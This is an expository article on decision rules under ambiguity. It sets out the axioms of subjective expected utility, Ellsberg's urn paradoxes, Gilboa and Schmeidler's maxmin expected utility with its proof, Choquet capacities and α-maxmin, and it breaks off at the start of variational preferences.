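# Maxmin expected utility, average robust control and entropy-modified expected utility: their axioms and what they imply for choice

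## What problem do these criteria address?

Maxmin expected utility, average robust control and entropy-modified expected utility are rules from decision theory for ranking options whose results are uncertain. All three depart from the standard rule, subjective expected utility, under which an agent attaches a personal probability to every event and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. Maxmin expected utility replaces the single probability with a set of them and judges an option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Average robust control starts from several probability models, allows for each being somewhat wrong, and averages the results. Entropy-modified expected utility takes the probabilities as known and adjusts expected utility for how spread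 out the possible outcomes are.

Many people avoid bets with unknown odds, and no single probability can reproduce the pattern of their choices. This observation began the case for alternatives to the standard rule.

### States, acts and lotteries

A state is a full description of what is uncertain. A consequence is whatever the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a cook is deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The act "add the egg" leads to a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. The act "leave it out" leads to a small omelette in both states. The agent's preferences are a relation over acts. f ≽ g means she finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means she finds f strictly better, and f ~ g means she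 finds them equally good.

The statistician Leonard Savage used acts of this plain kind in 1954. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann added a second layer of uncertainty, and most later theory uses their version. They distinguished a horse race, which has no given odds, from a roulette wheel, whose odds are known. Under an Anscombe–Aumann act, the agent receives a roulette ticket that depends on which horse wins. Formally, an act is a function f from a set of states S to Δ(Z), the set of all lotteries over a set of prizes Z. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) still uses this setup. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so the agent faces only known odds.

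The extra layer makes it possible to mix acts. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1−α)g is the act that yields, in each state s, the lottery αf(s) + (1−α)g(s). For example, suppose a ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls, and f pays 100 dollars if it is red while g pays 100 dollars if it is black. Their half-and-half mixture gives a 50% chance of 100 dollars whichever colour is drawn, so it is a constant act even though f and g are not.

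### The axioms of subjective expected utility

In this setting five conditions on preferences are enough.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and f ≽ g, g ≽ h imply f ≽ h | The agent can compare any two acts, and her rankings are transitive |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h for some α, β in (0,1) | No act is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter |
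| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) for every s, then f ≽ g | An act with an equal or better lottery in every state is at least as good overall |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent cares about something |
| Independence | f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for every h and every α in (0,1) | Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking |

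An agent satisfies all five exactly when some utility function u and some probability p over states rank her acts by

V(f) = Σₛ p(s) u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in state s. Monotonicity does more work here than its innocent look suggests. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) likens it to a bridge, because it turns a comparison made state by state into a comparison of whole acts. The same paper treats completeness, the first half of weak order, as artificial and drops it. The criteria considered here keep both and put the pressure on independence.

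Anscombe and Aumann themselves started from slightly different assumptions. They assumed expected utility for roulette lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are themselves acts, and added monotonicity and a "reversal of order" condition (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). Under reversal of order, the agent does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. This condition matters for any argument that involves tossing a coin before choosing a bet.

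The usual defence of independence uses such a coin. Suppose it lands heads with probability α. On heads the agent gets whichever of f and g she chose, and on tails she gets h either way. What happens on tails should then not affect her choice. The axiom therefore rules out valuing a mixture for the way its parts offset each other. Gilboa and Schmeidler's intuitive objection is that independence ignores hedging. An agent may rank f and g equally and still care that h pays well in just those states where f pays badly.

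Savage had no lotteries to mix, and in his system the sure-thing principle carries the load. Write f_E h for the act that agrees with f on the event E and with h everywhere else. The principle is

f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E j ≽ g_E j.

If two acts have the same outcomes outside an event E, those outcomes cannot affect how the agent ranks the acts. This rules out any complementarity between states, such as valuing a prize on red more because yellow also pays. To infer beliefs from bets, Savage also required that the event the agent prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

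In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, independence implies the sure-thing principle. Let k be any act. The half-and-half mixture of f_E h with k_E j is the same act as the half-and-half mixture of f_E j with k_E h, since both yield ½f + ½k on E and ½h + ½j elsewhere. The same holds with g in place of f. By independence, f_E h and g_E h are ranked the same way as their mixtures with k_E j, and f_E j and g_E j are ranked the same way as their mixtures with k_E h. Since the two pairs of mixtures are identical, f_E h and g_E h are ranked the same way as f_E j and g_E j.

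### What a representation theorem establishes

A representation theorem shows that an agent obeys the five axioms exactly when she chooses as if she were maximising V for some u and p. The probability p is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature with different zeros and units.

The theorem implies nothing about the agent's mental processes, and she may never have computed an expectation. It is also compatible with either side of a philosophical dispute about whether u and p correspond to anything real. Some philosophers think utility measures something like strength of desire, while others think it is only a convenient summary of preferences. There is a similar dispute about probability.

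The uniqueness of p also requires that utility not vary with the state. Suppose an agent gives two states probability ½ each and uses the same u in both. Her choices fit equally well with probabilities ¼ and ¾ if utility is 2u in the first state and ⅔u in the second, because ¼ × 2 and ¾ × ⅔ both equal ½. So even when every axiom holds, inferring beliefs from choices depends partly on a convention about utility.

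The theorem lets us test whether any u and p of the required kind fit an agent's choices by checking those choices against the axioms. If her considered choices break an axiom, no such u and p will fit them, so we don't need to try candidates one at a time. Whether people obey the axioms, or should, is a separate question.

### Ellsberg's bets

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, describes choices of this sort. The first example has two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black. The other holds red and black balls in a proportion the agent knows nothing about. A winning bet pays 100 dollars and a losing one pays nothing. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred the 50–50 urn whether they were betting on red or on black.

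Let p be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, and let 100 dollars have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. Preferring the 50–50 urn for a bet on red requires p < ½, and preferring it for a bet on black requires 1 − p < ½, or p > ½. No value of p satisfies both. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which reverses both inequalities, and no value of p satisfies those either.

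The second example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Payoffs are in dollars.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A very common answer was I over II and IV over III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. The first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first. The choices also directly violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, and only that common payoff changes between the pairs. The pattern's appeal is understandable, because bet I wins with probability ⅓, whereas bet II wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to ⅔. Similarly, bet IV wins with probability ⅔, whereas bet III wins with a probability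 anywhere from ⅓ to 1.

The same conflict appears in the two-urn case when bets are mixed. Let f be the bet on red from the unknown urn and g the bet on black, with f ~ g. Their half-and-half mixture wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains, so it is as good as a bet on the 50–50 urn. Independence requires the mixture to be exactly as good as f, but the majority rank it higher. Ellsberg warned in a footnote that his subjects were not allowed to choose both colour and urn freely, because they could then create this mixture by tossing a coin to pick the colour, as Howard Raiffa had let students do.

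Risk aversion cannot explain these choices. An agent who prefers 50 dollars for certain to a coin toss for 100 has a concave utility function and violates no axiom. Ellsberg's bets have only two prizes, so the curvature of u doesn't affect how the agent ranks them. A cruder form of pessimism, based only on the worst and best payoffs, also fails. All four bets in the table have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff, so the agent would be indifferent among them.

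Ellsberg's evidence came from talking to people, many of them decision theorists with time to reflect. He reported that a number of them kept their choices after seeing the conflict. Laboratory results are more mixed. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that individuals' choices were as consistent with expected utility under uncertainty as under risk. The comparison of urns is also older than Ellsberg. In *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn*, Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023) trace the aversion to betting on unknown proportions back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Frank Knight discussed the same comparison that year but concluded that someone who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

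### Four things that look alike

Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what sets the unknown urn apart. Ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the agent's information about the odds. More data need not remove it, since ample evidence can conflict. A small sample doesn't help much either, as people made roughly the same choices after drawing one red and one black ball from the unknown urn.

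Later theory distinguishes more kinds of uncertainty. The online textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* uses "risk" for unknown outcomes with known probabilities, "ambiguity" for not knowing what weights to put on rival probability models, and "misspecification" for the unknown ways in which a model gets the probabilities wrong. An agent who has counted the balls in an urn herself faces risk. If instead two colleagues report different counts and she cannot tell how far to trust either, she faces ambiguity about which model is right. If she suspects that both miscounted, she has to worry about misspecification, because the true composition may match neither report. The reports she takes seriously are her structured models, each written q, and her belief over them is π.

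A fourth source of reluctance is complexity aversion, which can arise even when the agent knows every probability. Suppose an urn contains balls of forty colours, each colour pays a different prize, and the agent knows how many balls there are of each colour. She may still prefer a simple two-prize gamble with the same expected utility because the forty-prize one is tiresome to think through. An observer who sees only that she turned down a gamble cannot tell whether complexity or ambiguity put her off.

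Expected utility accounts for only the first of the four. The utility function u captures attitudes to risk. Given a belief π over models, the agent averages the models into one probability and treats it like a probability she knows from counting the balls. The calculation includes neither the number of prizes nor her doubt about the models.

### Two entropies

Criteria that do register the other three need ways of measuring probabilities, and two measures recur. Both use logarithms, here natural ones.

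Relative entropy measures how far one probability departs from another:

R(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)).

Let q give red probability 0.7 and let p give it 0.5. Then R(p‖q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087. Relative entropy is zero only when p and q coincide, and it is infinite when p gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under q. Swapping p and q here gives about 0.082, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

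Shannon entropy measures how spread out a single probability is:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) ln p(x),

where x runs over the possible outcomes. For a gamble with chances 0.7 and 0.3, H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611. Even chances give the two-outcome maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and a sure thing gives zero. The sizes of the prizes play no part: winning 1 dollar or nothing has the same Shannon entropy as winning 1,000 dollars or nothing at the same odds.

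With two outcomes, the relative entropy of a distribution with respect to the uniform one is ln 2 minus its Shannon entropy, here 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082. But the two measures have different uses. Relative entropy compares a probability that the agent fears with her model, so it suits doubts about models. Shannon entropy describes the shape of a single given distribution, so an agent can use it even if she has no doubts about her model.

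### A small bet for comparing criteria

One urn bet is enough to bring out most of the differences. A ball from the urn pays 1 unit of utility if it is red and 0 if it is black. The agent has two structured models. Under one, red has probability 0.3, and under the other 0.7. She believes each with weight ½. Expected utility values the bet at

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5.

A bet on black is also worth 0.5, as is either bet on an urn that the agent knows to be half red. An expected-utility maximiser will therefore pay nothing to switch to the known urn.

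## What did Gilboa and Schmeidler prove about sets of priors?

A set of probabilities can fit the majority's choices in Ellsberg's urns, which no single probability can do. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989; working paper 1986), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed exactly which preferences rank acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. They kept weak order, continuity, monotonicity and non-degeneracy, and replaced independence with two weaker axioms.

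*Certainty independence* requires that, for all acts f and g, every constant act x and every α in (0,1), f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x.

*Uncertainty aversion.* For all acts f and g and every α in (0,1), if f ~ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ f.

Full independence implies both, so every expected-utility maximiser satisfies them. The theorem covers acts that yield finitely many different lotteries. An agent satisfies the six axioms exactly when some non-constant utility function u and some non-empty, closed, convex set C of probabilities over states rank her acts by

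V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under p. The set C is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If C contains a single prior, the formula is subjective expected utility. Non-degeneracy matters only for uniqueness: an agent who is indifferent among all acts fits a constant u with any C whatever.

"Convex" means that C contains every weighted average of its members. This doesn't restrict behaviour, because an act's expected utility under an average of two priors lies between its expected utilities under the two, so adding averages never changes the minimum. An agent who considers only the models "30% red" and "70% red" therefore makes the same choices as one who also considers every proportion in between. The theorem uses the larger set because otherwise many sets would fit the same choices.

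### The urn bets under maxmin

Suppose that, for the urn with those two structured models, C contains every prior that gives red a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst prior for a bet on red gives red a probability of 0.3, so the bet is worth 0.3. The worst prior for a bet on black gives red a probability of 0.7, so this bet is also worth 0.3. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets has an expected utility of 0.5 under every prior. The agent would give up as much as 0.2 in utility to swap either bet for the same bet on an urn she knows to be half red.

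The agent values the red bet as if the urn were 30% red and the black bet as if it were 70% red. Maxmin expected utility accommodates Ellsberg's three-colour urn because it lets the agent use a different prior for each act. Machina and Siniscalchi worked through the case in which C contains every prior that gives red probability ⅓.

| Bet | Pays on | Worst prior in C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | Any | ⅓ |
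| II | Black | No black balls | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | No yellow balls | ⅓ |
| IV | Black or yellow | Any | ⅔ |

The agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. She also values III no more than I, even though III also pays on yellow, which looks too cautious. A smaller set C avoids that and still gives the majority's rankings, as long as it fixes red at ⅓ and lets black range from somewhat below ⅓ to somewhat above it.

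### How the axioms produce the set

The proof starts with constant acts. If f, g and x are all constant, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom for lotteries, so the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the utility function u.

The next step assigns every act a value. An act f is no better than the best lottery it might yield and no worse than the worst, so by continuity some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as f. The value of f is the utility of that mixture. By monotonicity, this value depends only on the act's utility profile, the list of utilities it yields across states. On the urn, the red bet has profile (1, 0) and the black bet (0, 1). I(a) denotes the value of profile a.

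Certainty independence then implies that I scales and shifts with the utility profile. Let f have profile a, and let y be a constant act with f ~ y, so that u(y) = I(a). Mixing each with a constant act of utility 0, with weight α on f and y, gives two equally good mixtures, so I(αa) = αI(a). For example, halving the utility in every state halves the value. Mixing with a constant act of utility c instead gives, after rescaling, I(a + c) = I(a) + c, so adding the same utility in every state adds that amount to the value.

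Uncertainty aversion makes I concave. If a and b have the same value, the axiom gives I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b). If a is worth γ more than b, adding γ to b in every state gives a profile with the same value as a. The axiom then applies to a and the raised profile, and subtracting ½γ from both sides gives the inequality for a and b.

In the last step, since I is concave, the profiles worth more than a given profile b form a convex set, so they all lie on one side of a flat surface through b. Monotonicity makes the surface's coefficients nonnegative, and the shift property lets Gilboa and Schmeidler choose them to sum to one, so they form a probability, P_b. Under P_b, the expected utility of b is exactly I(b), and the expected utility of any other profile a is at least I(a). Let C be the smallest closed convex set containing P_b for every b. Every prior in C gives b an expected utility of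 at least I(b), and P_b gives it exactly I(b), so I(b) is the minimum expected utility of b over C.

In the urn example, a profile (x, y) is worth 0.3x + 0.7y if red pays more and 0.7x + 0.3y if black pays more. The two pairs of coefficients are the priors at the two ends of C.

Uniqueness follows from a similar argument. If two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a prior outside the other, and some act would have a lower minimum expected utility under that set than under the other. But the agent is indifferent between that act and some constant act, which has the same utility under both sets, so the act's two minimums must be equal.

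### Dropping one axiom at a time

Without uncertainty aversion, the proof still establishes the scale and shift properties but can't go further, because the functional I need not be concave and the separating surface may not exist. For example, an agent who judges each act by its *highest* expected utility over C satisfies the other five axioms. She violates uncertainty aversion because she values the red and black bets at 0.7 each but their mixture at only 0.5.

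Those five axioms still imply a set of priors, but not that the agent values an act at its lowest expected utility over that set. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci showed in 2004 that any agent who satisfies the axioms values an act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over some set of priors, with weights that may differ from act to act. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) recount this result in *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*.

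Dropping certainty independence instead allows an agent's ranking of two acts to change when both are mixed with the same sure utility. Suppose an agent values an act at the geometric mean of its expected utilities under the two models, and no prize has negative utility. Her preferences satisfy uncertainty aversion and the other four axioms. She values the red bet at √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.458, so she is indifferent between the bet and a sure utility of that amount. But she values a half-and-half mixture of the red bet and a sure 2 at about 1.246, and the same mixture of the sure 0.458 and a sure 2 at only 1.229, so she prefers the mixture containing the bet.

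In the proof, the shift property fails. The coefficients of the flat surface at the red bet add up to about 1.09, so they are not a probability and cannot belong to any set of priors C. If certainty independence failed even among constant acts, the proof would no longer yield a utility function either, so theorists who weaken the axiom usually keep independence for lotteries. One such weakening keeps the shift property but drops the scale property, which leads to variational preferences.

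### Hedging, constant acts and the size of C

Concavity means that a half-and-half mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. It is worth exactly the average if the same prior is worst for both acts, and more otherwise. For example, a mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black is worth more than the average because the two bets have opposite worst cases. Mixing a bet on red with a larger bet on red gives only the average, since both have the same worst case.

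A constant act has the same expected utility under every prior, so it cannot offset another act's variation across priors. An equal mixture of the red bet and a known 50% chance of the prize is therefore worth 0.4, halfway between the red bet's 0.3 and the known chance's 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler defended certainty independence partly by arguing that an agent can picture mixtures with a constant act more easily than mixtures with an arbitrary one, and so is less likely to reverse her preferences.

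Mixing in these axioms means randomising. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, contrast it with diversification, in which an investor holds part of each asset and so secures some wealth in every state. The maxmin agent hedges by replacing ambiguity with known odds. When the odds are already known, she maximises expected utility, so maxmin cannot explain the violations of expected utility under known odds that Maurice Allais described in 1953.

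Constant acts are also used to compare two agents' ambiguity aversion. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives the definition due to Larry Epstein and to Ghirardato and Marinacci. One agent is more averse than another if, whenever she would accept an uncertain act in place of a sure outcome, the other would too. For two maxmin agents with the same u, this holds exactly when the more averse agent's set contains the other's. An agent with the set [0.4, 0.6] values the red bet at 0.4, one with [0.3, 0.7] values it at 0.3, and one with [0, 1] values it at 0. If the first two agents are offered a sure utility of 0.35 instead of the bet, the one with the wider set takes it and the other keeps the bet.

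### Schmeidler's capacities

David Schmeidler had already developed another model in which hedging can have value, which he published in 1989. His agent has a capacity ν instead of a set of priors. A capacity is a function that assigns each event a weight between 0 and 1, with an event getting at least as much weight as any event it contains. The weights of two separate events need not add up to the weight of their union. For the urn, the agent might give red 0.3, black 0.3 and "red or black" 1. The missing 0.4 reflects her lack of confidence in how to divide it between red and black.

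Multiplying each utility by the weight of its state and summing can value an act above one that yields more in every state. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example with three states of weight ½ each, in which an act with utilities 7, 8 and 9 is worth 12, while an act that yields 10 everywhere is worth only 10. Schmeidler instead used the Choquet integral, which starts from the lowest utility and adds each increase to the next higher utility, weighted by the capacity of the event that the agent gets at least that higher utility. On the urn, the red bet is worth 0 + 1 × ν(red) = 0.3.

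The matching axiom is comonotonic independence, under which mixing preserves rankings whenever the acts involved order the states the same way. It implies certainty independence, because a constant act is compatible with any ordering of the states, but it does not imply uncertainty aversion. A Choquet agent is uncertainty averse exactly when her capacity ν is convex, meaning that ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B. She is then also a maxmin agent, and her set of priors C is the core of ν, the set of all probabilities that give every event at least its capacity.

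Maxmin allows sets of priors that are not cores. Suppose an agent knows only that the first and third of three states are equally likely. An act with utilities 2, 1 and 0 has expected utility 1 under every prior she considers, so maxmin values it at 1. Let ν give each event its lowest probability over the same priors. Then ν is 0 for the first state and ½ for the first two together, so the act's Choquet value is 0 + 1 × ½ + 1 × 0 = ½. The two criteria agree on every bet with a single prize but disagree on this act. An observer who wants to recover C from choices therefore also needs to see how the agent ranks acts with several prizes.

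### What the set stands for

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from the agent's preferences, just as Savage's theorem derives p, so the theorem does not show that C is the set of probabilities she thinks possible. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) state in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that C need not equal any set of probabilities given to the agent from outside, or any set she has in mind.

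Agents with different beliefs can both choose as if their set of priors for red were the interval [0.3, 0.7]. One agent might use this interval because two colleagues reported 30% and 70% red, and she guards against either. Another might follow a rule that Ellsberg proposed. She forms a best estimate, then gives weight ρ to an act's expected utility under that estimate and weight 1 − ρ to its worst-case expected utility over all the distributions she cannot rule out. Suppose her estimate is 50% red, ρ is 0.6, and she can rule nothing out. The red bet is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, and so is the black one. She makes every choice that the agent with two colleagues makes, although she regards every composition from no red to all red as possible.

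So the size of C reflects both how little the agent knows and how cautiously she acts on it, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. An observer cannot separate the two from her choices alone.

In a statistical problem, C may come from outside, because the possible distributions of the data may be part of the problem's description. Abraham Wald had recommended the minimax rule, which minimises the largest expected loss, for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler observed that their axioms imply this rule if one takes C to be the given set of distributions.

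### Maxmin as a cautious completion

The 2010 paper, which Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote with Maccheroni and Marinacci, gives C a firmer interpretation by describing the agent with two preference relations. Under the "objectively rational" relation ≽\*, she prefers f to g if she can convince others that she is right, so many pairs of acts may be left unranked. The "subjectively rational" relation ≽^ describes what she chooses when she has to choose. It ranks every pair and requires only that nobody can convince her she is wrong.

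Independence suits ≽\* better than ≽^. If the agent can prove that f is at least as good as g, she can add the usual coin-toss argument to prove the same of their mixtures with h. But if she calls the red and black bets equally good because she knows nothing about the urn, she can still prefer their mixture to either bet without embarrassment, since only the mixture is free of ambiguity.

If ≽\* satisfies independence and the other basic conditions, with completeness required only for constant acts, it follows a unanimity rule that Truman Bewley had proposed, under which f ≽\* g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every prior in a set C. Two conditions link ≽^ to ≽\*. *Consistency* requires that f ≽^ g whenever f ≽\* g. *Caution* requires that f ≽^ g whenever f is constant and the agent cannot establish g ≽\* f. If ≽^ also satisfies completeness, certainty independence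 and the basic conditions, it is the maxmin relation with the same u and the same C. Uncertainty aversion no longer has to be an axiom because it follows from caution.

In the urn example, suppose the agent chooses between the red bet and a sure utility. If the sure utility is 0.25, every prior in [0.3, 0.7] favours the bet, so by consistency she takes it. If the sure utility is 0.4, the priors disagree, so by caution she takes the sure utility. She switches at 0.3, the bet's minimum expected utility over the set of priors.

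A slightly stronger form of caution, *default to certainty*, makes the preference for the constant act strict. With it, Gilboa and colleagues need only assume that ≽^ is complete, transitive and continuous. Let x be a constant act that the agent finds as good as f. If f had lower expected utility than x under any prior, she would strictly prefer x. So u(x) is at most the minimum expected utility of f across the priors. If u(x) were below that minimum, some constant act slightly better than x would still have no more expected utility than f under any prior, so she would strictly prefer f to x. Hence u(x) equals the minimum.

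### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Critics have often objected to judging an act by its worst expected utility alone. In the 2010 account, this pessimism comes from the caution axiom, but there is little argument for accepting the axiom. Gilboa and colleagues call caution much more demanding than consistency and grant that it is extreme if C represents hard evidence.

They reply that an agent who keeps consistency but drops caution can choose by maxmin over any closed convex subset of the priors that the evidence allows. With evidence for [0.3, 0.7], she might act on [0.4, 0.6], and if she accepts full independence, she acts on a single prior. She also partly decides what counts as hard evidence, much as a statistician chooses a significance level for a test. This answers the charge that maxmin forces an agent to fear everything she cannot exclude, but it means that C partly describes her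 temperament.

The reply does nothing for people who seek ambiguity, such as the minority who preferred Ellsberg's unknown urn for both colours. No C fits them, because the lowest probability of red and the lowest probability of black never add up to more than one. The α-maxmin criterion makes room for them by mixing the worst case with the best:

V(f) = α min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] + (1−α) max over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

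With C = [0.3, 0.7], the red bet is worth 0.7 − 0.4α, which is 0.3 at α = 1 (maxmin), 0.5 at α = ½ and 0.7 at α = 0. For a fixed C, a higher α means more ambiguity aversion, as defined by comparison with constant acts. Dembo and colleagues verify this property for a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

But α is hard to interpret when C is not fixed. An agent with α = 0.7 who considers every composition of the urn possible values the red bet at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. She ranks all acts on this urn just as the maxmin agent with [0.3, 0.7] does, so we cannot tell from her choices whether she is fairly pessimistic and has no information or is wholly pessimistic and has some. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar example for the three-colour urn.

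Axioms for α-maxmin also came late. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed some in 2004, but they turned out to hold only for α = 0 and α = 1. Hartmann's *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (2023) gave the first axiomatisation in the Anscombe–Aumann setting for every α except ½. The method, described in a draft by Hartmann (2021), pairs each α-maxmin agent with a "pessimistic twin" who has the same u and C but α = 1, then works back from the 1989 theorem.

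Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, use two preference relations, ≽\* and ≽^. If ≽\* follows the unanimity rule with the same C, it identifies C, and ≽^ then identifies α. They also axiomatise an updating rule in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately, whereas standard updating rules can be ill-defined when ≽^ is the only relation. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) also uses a pessimism weight, but adds it to all uncertainty-averse preferences, not just maxmin.

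### Requiring only perfect hedges

An alternative is to weaken uncertainty aversion. Nakamura and Yanagita illustrate what the axiom requires with an urn of red, green, blue and black balls in unknown proportions. One bet pays 100 dollars on red or green, and another pays 100 on blue or black. Their half-and-half mixture removes all the ambiguity, so it is easy to see why an agent might prefer it. In a second example, one bet pays 105 dollars on red and 95 on green, and the other pays 95 on red and 105 on green. Mixing these bets leaves the agent just as dependent on whether the ball is red or green rather than blue or black, but uncertainty aversion still requires her not to dislike the mixture.

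Their *weak uncertainty aversion* applies only when the mixture is a perfect hedge, equally good in every state. It differs from full uncertainty aversion when there are three colours, say red, green and blue, and the agent knows nothing about them. Suppose she is an α-maxmin agent with α = 0.6 and every prior in C. She values a bet on red at 0.4, and a bet on green at 0.4 too. Their mixture pays with probability ½ on red or green and never on blue, so its best case is only ½ and its value is 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. She values the mixture less than either bet, which violates uncertainty aversion. But she also values a bet against red at 0.4, and its mixture with the bet on red at 0.5, which satisfies the weak axiom. With only two states, as in the red-and-black urn, the weak axiom implies the full one.

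Nakamura and Yanagita proved that an agent satisfies the weak axiom and Gilboa and Schmeidler's other five exactly when some collection ℙ of sets of priors represents her preferences by

V(f) = min { max over P in ℙ of min over p in P of E_p[u(f)], min over P in ℙ of max over p in P of E_p[u(f)] }.

They call this cautious dual-self expected utility and explain it as a game between two sides of the agent, Optimism and Pessimism. In the first expression, Optimism picks a set P from the collection ℙ, and Pessimism then picks a prior from P. In the second, Pessimism picks the set and Optimism picks the prior. The agent adopts the lower of the two values. Suppose ℙ contains two sets, one with only the prior 0.3 and the other with only 0.7. The red bet's value is 0.7 when Optimism moves first and 0.3 when Pessimism does, so the bet is worth 0.3, as under maxmin. If the two sets are instead [0.3,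 0.6] and [0.4, 0.7], the values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the bet is worth 0.4.

Maxmin is the special case in which ℙ has one member or each member contains one prior. The α-maxmin criterion belongs to the family if and only if α is at least ½, and judging acts by their best case belongs only if C is a single prior. So the weak axiom still excludes agents who always favour ambiguity, but it admits those who avoid it in some bets and seek it in others.

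The 2010 account extends to this family. The agent's justified ranking may now violate transitivity as well as completeness, for example if she follows majority votes among experts. She considers f at least as good as g if ℙ contains a set of priors that all give f at least as high an expected utility as g. With a consistency condition and a rule favouring constant acts, her final ranking then follows cautious dual-self expected utility. Observing both rankings also largely determines ℙ, which the final ranking alone does not, because enlarging ℙ raises one of the two expressions and lowers the other.

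## How can a penalty on distorted probabilities replace a set of priors?

Under certainty independence, an agent's ranking cannot depend on how much ambiguity a choice involves. Suppose she prefers a sure utility of 0.4 to the bet on red from the urn with structured models of 30% and 70% red. If each option is mixed with a sure utility of 0, with weight 1/10 on the option, the sure 0.4 becomes a sure 0.04, and the bet pays with probability 0.03 under one model and 0.07 under the other. The mixed bet has almost no ambiguity left and pays with probability 0.05 on average, so an agent may reasonably prefer it to the sure 0.04. A maxmin agent with these two models still prefers the sure 0.04, because she values the mixed bet at 0.03.

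*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) replaced certainty independence with an axiom that allows the reversal.

*Weak certainty independence.* For all acts f and g, all constant acts x and y, and every α in (0,1), if αf + (1−α)x ≽ αg + (1−α)x, then αf + (1−α)y ≽ αg + (1−α)y.

Both comparisons use the same weight α, so the ranking can depend on the weight but not on the constant act. The agent may therefore switch to the bet when its weight falls from 1 to 1/10. If she does, she must still choose the mixed bet when the other nine-tenths give a utility of 5 instead of 0. Certainty independence implies this weaker axiom because it requires both comparisons to agree with the ranking of f and g themselves.

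Certainty independence implies that an agent's ambiguity aversion stays the same when every utility rises by the same amount (constant absolute aversion) and when every utility is multiplied by the same positive factor (constant relative aversion). *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) explains that weak certainty independence keeps only the first property. *A test of (weak) certainty independence* (2023) reports experimental results that conflict with both axioms.

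### The variational representation

Keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, and put weak certainty independence in place of certainty independence. Maccheroni and his co-authors proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some non-constant utility function u and some cost function c rank her acts by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }.

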